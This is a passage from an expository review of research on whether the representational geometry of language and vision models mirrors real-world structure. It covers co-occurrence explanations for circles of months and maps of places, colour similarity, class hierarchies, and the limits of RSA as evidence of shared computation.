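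Years don't wrap around as months do. Karkada and colleagues derive waves with fractional numbers of cycles for an evenly spaced sequence with two ends. The slowest wave rises over most of the range and the next one forms an arch, so plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe. The faster waves add ripples to it. For places, the waves run in two directions and produce a curved sheet.

The waves also explain why linear probes work so well. We can approximate a straight line, such as the sequence of dates, by adding up waves, with the slow ones giving a rough date and the faster ones sharpening it. Karkada and colleagues proved that the error shrinks steadily as the probe receives more components. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that, as they gave their probes more principal components, the predictions fell into the right order long before the values were accurate. Counts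 alone would produce a similar gap, though Gurnee and Tegmark took it as evidence that the model explicitly represents space and time.

### Where the real vectors depart from the calendar

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They also took vectors from Gemma 2 2B, the small language model in the water-word example. In both, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous American states, they compared maps of the leading components with what the theory predicts if co-occurrence depends only on distance. The agreement was good, but they judged it by eye and also chose the theory's two free parameters by eye.

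One exception is the word vector for "May", which sits off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma's vector for the bare word is also off the circle, but it moves towards the circle when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. Gemma splits years into digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found hints that GPT2-small, an early language model, spaces the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with larger gaps between recent years.

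These features come from what people write about and from how a tokenizer splits the text, not from the calendar. We should expect them if the vectors reflect the text wherever it differs from the world.

### Deleting the months from the counts

If the circle came from phrases like "between March and May", it should vanish once such phrases no longer count. Karkada and colleagues write in their abstract that they tested this by removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, they left the text alone and reset the entries for every pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. Each month kept its counts with all words that aren't months.

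The researchers then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table, from which they had deleted the month-to-month entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May" when finding the main directions), and their dot products came close to the deleted entries, so the information must have come from other words. A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was also enough to restore the circle, but a table with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words was not.

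Their explanation is that many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" and "beach" with "August", because the use of these words depends on the time of year. In their model, each word *i* has a peak date $t_i$, and its chance of appearing at time *t* is $P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$, where *g* is largest at zero. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their peak dates, which is translation symmetry again. Here the symmetry follows from a hidden cause, the time of year, and covers the whole seasonal vocabulary. The eigenvalues of the slow waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while resetting the month pairs changes only 144 of 625 million entries.

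An earlier study, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, found evidence against this. It controlled how often city names appeared together and found that traditional word-vector models needed direct co-occurrence to rebuild a map, although a model that stores individual instances did not. The amount of text and the type of model may explain the difference, since the result of Karkada and colleagues depends on many other words carrying the same signal. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a result closer to theirs for whole texts. After the researchers masked years, events and people's names, the vectors still carried information about when the texts were from. These results are preliminary, and changes in grammar over time could also explain them.

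### Seven days with nothing between them

Word statistics can place the weekdays on a circle, but a representation of time should also place Monday evening closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in language models, and reported that phrases for later times of day shifted a weekday's vector towards the next day. This would mean that the circle represents time continuously.

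Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the hour of the day moves weekday vectors around their circle in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences giving a clock time and a weekday, the hour shifted the vectors around the circle by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

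They then changed the vectors and asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector halfway to the next day's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along the direction outside the circle that separated late from early times moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day there.

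Positions between days on the circle don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. When a sentence said that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it towards Tuesday. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the vectors formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is real but consists of seven separate states in calendar order. They add that weekdays are themselves discrete, and that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

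A match score covers only the items in the stimulus set. For example, a model's representations of the seven days could match the calendar perfectly, but the score would give no information about the representation space between them.

### What a language model adds to the counts

Language models learn far more than which pairs of words appear together, so the derivation may not fully cover them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average effect of a model's attention layers, which pass information between words, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. This could explain why those statistics would still shape the model's vectors.

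Other results show that shared neighbours aren't the only source of structure. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small models on artificial languages in which, for example, a dark red small circle always had the answer "red circle", and a red square had an unrelated answer. They used RSA to compare the models' representations with a table counting the attributes that inputs shared. The match rose early in training, although red circles and red squares never shared an answer. In larger models, it then faded as the vectors for different answers became equally far apart. The inputs did share words like "dark red", so the structure still came from the data, but not from shared next words.

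*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on structure that appeared only in the prompt, not in the training text. The prompt traced a random walk on a hidden four-by-four grid, with each step represented by one of four arbitrary tokens assigned to that position. After a long enough walk, the model gave higher scores to tokens from neighbouring positions than to others. Karkada and colleagues suspect that language models solve such tasks by working out co-occurrence statistics within the prompt.

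Barenholtz (2026) makes the most direct comparison for real places and people in *World Properties without World Models*. He repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on their data, but replaced the language model's activations with fixed word vectors. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He also tried *entity vectors*, which are also fixed, but each belongs to a single Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have different vectors.

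| Source of the vectors | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries: *r* (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
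| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors have an advantage because each one already stands for a specific entity, such as one particular Paris, and because Gurnee and Tegmark took their places from Wikipedia. Even so, these vectors involve no processing of the input, and they matched the R² of one language model for places and of the other for dates. Locations predicted from Llama-2 were clearly more precise.

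Barenholtz also predicted each place's position from its country label alone, using the country's average position, and reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the language models. So Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country membership was well founded, and an R² of 0.9 for places worldwide is little evidence that a model arranges the cities of France correctly. Word associations can sort places this coarsely. For example, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

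When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training, the probes did worse than guessing the average position, whichever kind of vector they used. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, since the probe can then still learn from the country's neighbours.

But one of Barenholtz's results favours the language models. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The probe's ordering of places within a country still correlated with their true order, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what fixed word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations hold some finer geographic information that simple word vectors don't account for. Barenholtz says this could come from richer word associations or from something of a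 different kind, and that his comparisons can't distinguish the two.

### Explained, or explained away?

The derivation shows that the statistics of text themselves share the structure of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark were therefore wrong to present "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world as alternatives.

A sceptic can argue that if counting words produces the circle and the map, finding them in a language model is no evidence of anything beyond word counting. Marcus quotes a joke by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati that makes a similar point. The number of hits in a Google search may track physical facts, but nobody seriously thinks that Google Search has a model of physics. The kinks at the world wars also support the sceptic, because there the vectors follow the writing about those years rather than the calendar.

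The other reading is that Karkada and colleagues have explained how the structure of the world gets into the vectors. People ski in winter, so they write about skiing and December together, and the counts of words that appear together reflect the cycle of the seasons. Explaining how mercury expands in a thermometer doesn't show that the thermometer fails to measure temperature. The deletion test strengthens this reading. The circle survived because the use of hundreds of ordinary words varies with the time of year, whereas a circle that came only from lists of months would have reflected a habit of writers. Karkada and colleagues describe such models as developing "a form of perceptual grounding", though they trained on text alone.

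The Middle-earth result poses a problem for both sides. The sceptic can point out that the method produces a map of a place that doesn't exist. But the map matches Tolkien's description, so the counts do contain information about the layout of whatever the text is about.

The debunking undermines the strong claim that a good probe or RSA score shows a model has worked out geography or the calendar in a way that goes beyond associations between words. It doesn't undermine the weaker claim that the arrangement of the vectors mirrors the world, since a correspondence learned from text is still a correspondence. However, that correspondence is only as reliable as the text. Researchers who report one should also report how well fixed word vectors do on the same items, as Barenholtz recommends.

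He also proposes testing items whose true place or date differs from what their associations suggest. Gaiman, a town in Argentina founded by Welsh settlers, would be a natural case. Word associations should pull its vector partway towards Wales. If a language model's vectors still put it in the right part of Patagonia, at the right distances from its neighbours, averaged associations alone could not explain the match.

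## Do models mirror how colours and categories resemble one another?

Text contains many statements about where towns are, but very few about how similar crimson is to scarlet. Researchers have therefore used colour to test whether a model can learn, from text alone, the structure of something people learn by looking. They usually compare the model with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

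### Colour words in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested three language models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used data from a study in which 51 Americans gave one-word names to 330 colour samples called Munsell chips. They averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given each name, and kept the 18 most common names for representational similarity analysis. The reference therefore depends on how English speakers use colour words as well as on human eyesight.

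To get a vector for each name, the researchers put it into 366 sentences built from templates such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the results. They also tried random sentences from the web, and the name alone. They compared the two tables of similarities with Kendall's τ. For names in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.23 to 0.26, and the average over layers was 0.16 to 0.20. A τ of 0.25 means that about 62% of pairs of similarities are in the same order in both tables, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no correlation was significant. RoBERTa reached 0.33 at one layer for names without a sentence, but scores in that set-up averaged close to zero across layers, so the best layer alone can mislead.

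Their second analysis trained a linear probe to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the vectors of the names people had given it. Even after they subtracted the variance the probe could explain with the chips' coordinates randomly shuffled, the best layers scored between 0.73 and 0.78. This is weaker evidence than the RSA result, despite the high scores, because neighbouring chips mostly have the same names and so nearly the same vectors. The probe therefore only has to learn where the chips for each name lie, and even random vectors for the names would probably do well. Raw co-occurrence counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, almost as high as the language models.

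RSA separated the systems better. Raw counts scored 0.11 to 0.17, and fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, scored 0.23, the same as ELECTRA in the template sentences. The language models therefore clearly outperformed raw counts but hardly outperformed good word vectors.

Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds more often cool. Colour names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, and names that modify many different nouns matched better. Both patterns suggest that the match comes from how people use the words. Abdou and colleagues also cite studies in which people blind from birth showed a good grasp of which colours are similar,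 so language can evidently carry some of this structure.

### From "red" to "mysterious skyscape"

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with names invented by visitors to a website. They scored each name for subjectivity and concreteness, counting "red pine brown" as concrete and "mysterious skyscape" as abstract. Vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 matched CIELAB-style colour coordinates poorly overall, and the match weakened as the names became more subjective. FastText again did about as well as the language models.

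The models did much better at comparing two descriptions. After seeing ten examples, they filled the gap in sentences like "rotten meat red is ... than ripe red pepper", choosing from 81 comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter". They often ranked the right word first, and subjective names were no harder than plain ones. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that the models contain some structure that a linear map to colour coordinates can't recover. The descriptions themselves may also explain part of the success, since the word "rotten" alone suggests a darker red than "ripe".

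In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, the same researchers (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used CKA to compare CIELAB with vectors from the more recent models Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. On samples of 122 English descriptions, each model's best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and its last layer between 0.08 and 0.17. They describe a window in the early and middle layers where the match is strongest. In this test, however, three of the five text-only models matched human colour vision best at layer 0. The vectors compared at that layer are averages of the tokens' fixed vectors, before the model has processed them.

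Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those such as "dull teal" peaked at 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models reflect perception mainly where language names a standard category. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that "dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged vectors are alike whatever a model has learned about green.

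Loyola and colleagues also checked whether colours were arranged the same way in different languages. Between pairs of languages, CKA averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. These scores are well above those for CIELAB, and they conclude that the geometry the models share across languages reflects colour language rather than colour perception. Their claim that a better match predicts better performance on colour tasks has weaker support, because only one in eight of the 120 correlations they calculated between similarity measures and probe accuracy was significant.

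### Asking for the similarities

Another method is to ask a language model how similar pairs of things are and build a table from its answers. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) did this with GPT models and found significant correlations with human ratings for colours, pitch, loudness, taste, consonants and timbre. It also reports that the answers reproduced the colour wheel, the circle of hues. It treats the models' answers as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains.

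Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the colours as the six-character codes used on web pages. Besides calculating Spearman's correlation, the researchers ran an algorithm that takes two unlabelled tables of distances between colours and searches for the pairing of colours that makes the tables agree best. They then counted how many colours the algorithm had paired with themselves.

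| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman's correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (the red, green and blue values of a screen) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would pair about 1% of colours correctly. GPT-4 and CIELAB score almost equally well on correlation, but only GPT-4's table was close enough in detail to identify individual colours. CIELAB's correlation with people's ratings is only 0.71 (second row), so in studies that use CIELAB as a reference, a model that reproduced human judgments perfectly would still fall well short of a perfect score.

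These results measure the models' answers, and a model could give good answers without representing colours at the right distances from one another in any layer. For example, it could work out the similarity from the two colour codes each time.

### Networks that receive the colours

Image networks differ in that their input contains the colours. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) tested eleven of them on the 330 Munsell chips, shown as shaded spheres. As a reference, it gave each chip degrees of membership in 86 overlapping colour categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people, so that a chip could be partly red and partly dark red. Because people's categories partly follow CIELAB, the paper used a partial correlation to remove the contribution of CIELAB distances.

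Two masked autoencoders, networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, matched best. Their correlations were 0.67 before the adjustment and 0.46 to 0.47 after it, while no other network exceeded 0.58 before or 0.28 after. Networks trained to match pictures with captions did worse, and one of them had no correlation left after the adjustment. Filling in pixels requires exact colours, whereas matching a caption often doesn't, which would explain the difference. But the networks also differed in training data and size, so Igali and Shamoi report only an association.

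Colour words may also affect how a model arranges colours. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for 100 evenly spaced hues from a vision language model. The hues formed a closed loop, but the greens were bunched together, which the paper attributes to the influence of the word "green". However, the experiment took its hues from the HSV colour wheel, which spaces them by a formula on screen values. A wide stretch of that wheel looks green to people, so a loop based on human vision would bunch the greens as well. Separating the two explanations would require a reference based on human colour perception, such as CIELAB, and speakers of a language that divides the greens differently.

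### How image networks arrange their classes

Researchers can control how much the labels for animals and objects reveal about their similarity. Each picture in the Mini-ImageNet collection has one of 100 labels, which the network treats as unrelated, so the labels don't indicate that two breeds of dog have anything in common.

Filus and Żarski trained six networks on these pictures for 400 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked how similar the classes became to one another. They measured this similarity in the last layer, where each class has its own weight vector. The network scores a class by taking the dot product of that vector and the picture's activation vector, so the weights work as a template for the class. They compared the cosine similarities between these templates with WordNet's path similarities.

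Agreement with WordNet rose mostly within the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept improving for 50 to 100 epochs. Agreement then dipped slightly and levelled off, higher for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. The most similar classes moved closer together until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, then moved apart as the models learned to distinguish them, which plausibly explains the dip. Training on a second dataset, CIFAR-100, gave the same three phases.

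The level of agreement is harder to interpret than how it changes. Filus and Żarski measured agreement as the cosine between two tables of numbers from 0 to 1, without subtracting the averages. Two unrelated tables of positive numbers can have a high cosine. A transformer they deliberately trained badly provides some check, since its agreement with WordNet was clearly lower.

The networks' mistakes also changed during training. For each wrong answer, the researchers ranked all classes by their WordNet similarity to the correct one and recorded the wrong answer's position. Late in training, the average position was about a quarter of the way down the list, compared with halfway for random guesses. At epoch 5, the networks often confused unrelated things. By epoch 299, most of the remaining errors involved difficult pictures, such as a dog hidden in a box.

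Filus and colleagues measured how specific the similarities are. They linked each class to the classes with the most similar templates, then found the level of each linked pair's lowest shared ancestor in WordNet, where deeper levels are more specific. The average level was about 7 to 8 for the eight networks and 8 to 9 for links built from WordNet itself. They call the networks' similarities highly specific, which seems generous, because level 7 is "animal" for a dog and "container" for a garbage truck. However, WordNet's own links are not much deeper for these 100 classes.

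A second set of links joined the classes that each network confused most often. In networks with deeper similarities, more of the confused classes also had similar templates. This is partly because two classes with similar weights get similar scores for any picture, but it does mean that the network's output depends on how its templates are arranged. The templates also reveal similarities that no taxonomy contains. One network had similar templates for "robin" and "stage", possibly because photographs of both often have the sky behind them.

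### Do the labels or the pictures supply the hierarchy?

The networks of Filus and Żarski could not have learned from their labels that dogs belong together, so they must have learned it from the pictures. Results from two networks trained without class labels support this. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone and CLIP from pictures with captions, and Filus and colleagues measured depths of about 7.5 to 7.9 for them, at least as high as for most of the networks trained on labels. They had to compute these depths from average activation vectors instead of templates, so the comparison is only approximate.

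Labels can still change the arrangement a great deal. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) trained one network design, InceptionV3, on the same photographs with either 1,000 fine labels, such as "Dalmatian", or 308 broad ones, such as "dog".

In the broad-label network, the activation vectors in the last hidden layer formed a clear tree with three main branches: dogs, other natural things, and artificial things. In the fine-label network, Peterson and colleagues found no clear hierarchy, and the dog breeds lay in several separate clusters. The broad-label network also better predicted people's similarity ratings for 7,140 pairs of pictures, explaining 57% of the variance compared with 38% for the fine-label network.

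None of the 308 labels means "natural" or "artificial", so that division in the tree must come from the pictures. The separate branch for dogs probably reflects the collection, in which more than 10% of the pictures show dogs. The researchers also took the network trained on fine labels and retrained only its last block of layers with broad labels added. This raised the explained variance to 57% too. The earlier layers must already have contained the information the last block needed to group the breeds together, although they had never been trained with the label "dog".

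These findings seem to conflict with the hierarchy that Filus and Żarski found under fine labels. They examined class templates for only 100 classes, whereas Peterson and colleagues examined vectors for individual pictures from 1,000 classes, many of them closely related breeds. Training with fine labels penalises confusing two breeds as much as confusing a dog with a teapot, so it pushes the breeds apart even when they look alike. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar tension in their small language models, where shared structure appeared early and then faded.

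Peterson and colleagues also repeated a test from child psychology. People who see one Dalmatian with the invented name "dax" usually extend the name to other dogs. The networks whose training included broad labels did this too, but the network trained only on fine labels hardly did. Children hear the same animal called both "dog" and "Dalmatian", so their experience is closer to training on both broad and fine labels than to the usual training of image networks.

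### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why a network should learn that animals differ from plants before it learns that canaries differ from salmon. They studied networks simple enough to solve exactly. Each item, such as "canary", has its own input, and the network applies two layers of weights, with no other operation between them, to output a list of the item's properties.

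To extend their example slightly, suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose can all grow. The animals can move and the plants have roots. Only the canary can fly, only the salmon can swim, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. A *singular value decomposition* splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. The strongest pattern here covers what all four items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose.

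For each pattern, the network has one weight in each layer, and their product *a* is how much of the pattern it has learned. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, $s-a$. If the two weights start out equal, then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where τ sets the speed of training. While *a* is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, so strong patterns take off first. The time to get from a small starting value ε to within ε of *s* is about

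$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

A network with a single layer of weights has no second weight to slow the start, and its time is $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which hardly depends on *s*. With ε = 0.001, the example gives these times:

| Pattern | Strength *s* | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 τ | 7.9 τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 τ | 7.5 τ |
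| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 τ | 6.9 τ |

For part of training, the two-layer network separates animals from plants but barely separates the two animals. Its vectors for canary and salmon are close together, and its output for "salmon can fly" rises to nearly 0.4 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones. They also proved more generally that the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones when items inherit their properties through a family tree with occasional changes.

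The early surge that Filus and Żarski observed fits this account, but the theory assumes that the inputs have no similarity to one another, so all similarity comes from shared outputs. If every item had only its own label as output, every pattern would have the same strength and no hierarchy would appear. The theory therefore applies more directly to broad labels, which give different breeds the same output. In networks with only fine labels, the similarity has to come from the pictures, which the theory leaves out.

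### Trees from word counts

Language models have no class labels, and their training text rarely sets out a taxonomy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain their hierarchies with the kind of argument that Karkada and colleagues used for months and places. They first checked that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often on average, relative to chance. The co-occurrence score fell roughly exponentially with the number of links *d* between two words. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted

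$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235d}.$$

The tree has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". If co-occurrence followed this curve exactly, it would determine the principal directions of the word vectors. One direction would give every word on the plant side a plus and every word on the animal side a minus, leaving out "organism". Nearby words on the same side would reinforce each other, and the distant words on the other side would offset little of this. A direction separating "bird" from "fish" would be weaker because it involves only two words.

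With the fitted curve, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, for a direction in which all seven words have the same sign. The direction that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.71, and the directions for the two splits below it, flower from tree and bird from fish, have 1.80 each. Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits come in this order, from broad to fine, in any tree that branches evenly in two, if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance.

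They tested the prediction on many small trees drawn from WordNet. The main directions of word2vec vectors matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. The same was true of Gemma 2B, a language model, but for that test they took the fixed vectors the model uses to score each word as a possible next word, not its activation vectors.

Nava and Wyart also reproduced an earlier finding by Park and colleagues, who had proposed that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", should be at right angles to the general concept's vector. Park and colleagues reasoned that using such vectors to change a bird into a fish should leave it an animal. Vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the fitted curve alone had nearly the same right angles, so the pattern is weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

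The theory strictly covers only models like word2vec, and the tests left out words with several meanings. The theory also describes averages, so individual pairs of words can depart from it. If writers often mention whales and sharks together, a model that learns from co-occurrence should place the two closer than WordNet does, for the same reason that it places most birds near other birds.

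## Does the same geometry mean the same computation?

Even if a layer's distances follow a taxonomy or a map and chance can't explain the match, the network may not work with that structure, because two networks' model matrices can agree while the networks respond to quite different properties of the inputs. Networks with different distances don't have to work differently either, since they can give the same answer to every input even when their model matrices disagree.

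### Stretching a layer

A small network might receive a whale, a shark or a dog and output the animal's name. Its middle layer has three units and produces (1, 0, 0) for the whale, (0, 1, 0) for the shark and (0, 0, 1) for the dog, so every pair of vectors is √2, or about 1.41, apart. If we multiply all the weights leading into the shark's unit by ten and divide all the weights leading out of it by ten, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same for any input. But the shark's vector is now (0, 10, 0), which is √101, or about 10.05, from each of the others.

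| | Whale–dog | Whale–shark | Dog–shark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Shark's unit stretched tenfold | 1.41 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Dog's unit stretched tenfold | 10.05 | 1.41 | 10.05 |

Stretching the shark's unit makes the distances agree perfectly with the levels of the animals' shared ancestors in WordNet, while stretching the dog's unit makes them agree perfectly with the table based on habitat and body shape. Networks that compute the same function can thus score perfectly against either reference, even though the two references have a correlation of −0.5 with each other.

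In a network with two layers of weights and no other operation between them, any invertible matrix *Q* has the same effect:

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The hidden vector changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, and the output stays the same. The stretch in the table doesn't change cosine distances, because each vector keeps its direction, but a *Q* that also mixes the units does change them. Most real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, stretching a single unit by a positive factor still cancels out.

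Changing only the outgoing weights could make the network call all three animals "fish" without changing its middle layer or its match score.

### Noise in the weights narrows the choice

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weight settings that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors. To demonstrate this, they chose weights for a network that had to place items in a family tree so that the items' vectors formed the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task, but its similarity matrix didn't reflect the tree. When they moved networks at random through the set of such flexible solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks being compared computed the same function.

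In two narrower groups of solutions, the training data fix the similarity matrix completely, and only rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors remain free. One group keeps the hidden vectors and outgoing weights as small as possible, and the other keeps the incoming and outgoing weights as small as possible. In the family-tree task, the similarity matrix reflected the tree in the first group but mixed the tree with similarities among the inputs in the second. Comparing a network from each group with RSA therefore gives a score below 1, even when both compute the same function.

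Braun and colleagues then looked for pressures that would push a network into these groups. Performing well on new data doesn't, and neither does coping with noisy inputs, because the effect of input noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which *Q* leaves unchanged. Noise in the weights themselves does have this effect. An error in an outgoing weight does damage in proportion to the activity it multiplies, and an error in an incoming weight does damage in proportion to the outgoing weights that pass it on. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected error that depends on the solution is proportional to

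$$\lVert H\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

which adds up the squares of all the outgoing weights and of all the numbers in *H*, the table of the items' hidden vectors. If the original animal network has outgoing weights of 1 from each unit to its own name, this sum is 3 + 3 = 6. With one unit stretched tenfold it is 102 + 2.01, or about 104. The original layer is the best possible one here, because the three names have nothing in common.

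The geometry is less trivial when outputs overlap. Suppose the network had to list each animal's features from the earlier whale example, where the whale shares three of the six features with the shark and the other three with the dog. If each animal has its own separate input, the result of Braun and colleagues implies that the most robust layer places the whale equally far from the shark and the dog, which are about 1.6 times as far from each other. These distances follow from the features we asked for, so a different list would have produced a different geometry for the same three animals.

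Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units that have no effect on the output, and these also scrambled the similarity matrix. Most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

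Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a geometry like the elephant. Networks that start from small weights tend to develop geometries that reflect the task, and other theoretical work suggests that ordinary training favours small weights. The link between geometry and function therefore often holds in practice, but it comes from how the network was trained, so researchers can't assume it when they compare networks with different training histories.

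### Turning a ring of units

Stretching a layer or drawing an elephant requires deliberate interference. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found that training alone can produce a much milder change that also alters the matrix.

A model could have four units that respond to compass directions, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. If the units prefer north, east, south and west, each of those four stimuli activates a single unit, and any two of the four activity vectors are 1.41 apart. The model matrix then doesn't show which directions are neighbours. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, north activates the north-east and north-west units at 0.71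 each, and east activates the north-east and south-east units at 0.71 each. Neighbouring directions now share a unit, so their vectors are 1.00 apart, while opposite directions are still 1.41 apart, and the matrix shows a ring of directions.

A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either set of units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved more generally that such a turn makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike, as long as the readout turns too. But the similarity matrix stays the same only if the turn rotates or reflects the vectors in the layer's own space, which it doesn't do in many nonlinear layers. Their proof doesn't apply if some directions matter more than others, for example because most photographs are taken upright.

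The effect shrinks as more units cover the ring. For units as broadly tuned as these, the cosine similarity of two stimuli can vary by up to

$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

when *n*, the number of units, is a multiple of four. That is 0.50 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But a large layer isn't necessarily safe. In one experiment, continued training lined up fifteen units along just four directions, and in another a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

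The researchers also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Each network ended up with its own offset around the ring. The further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but the offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03). A low CKA in a case like this reflects an accident of training and isn't evidence that a network failed to learn the ring.

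### Easy features take up most of the space

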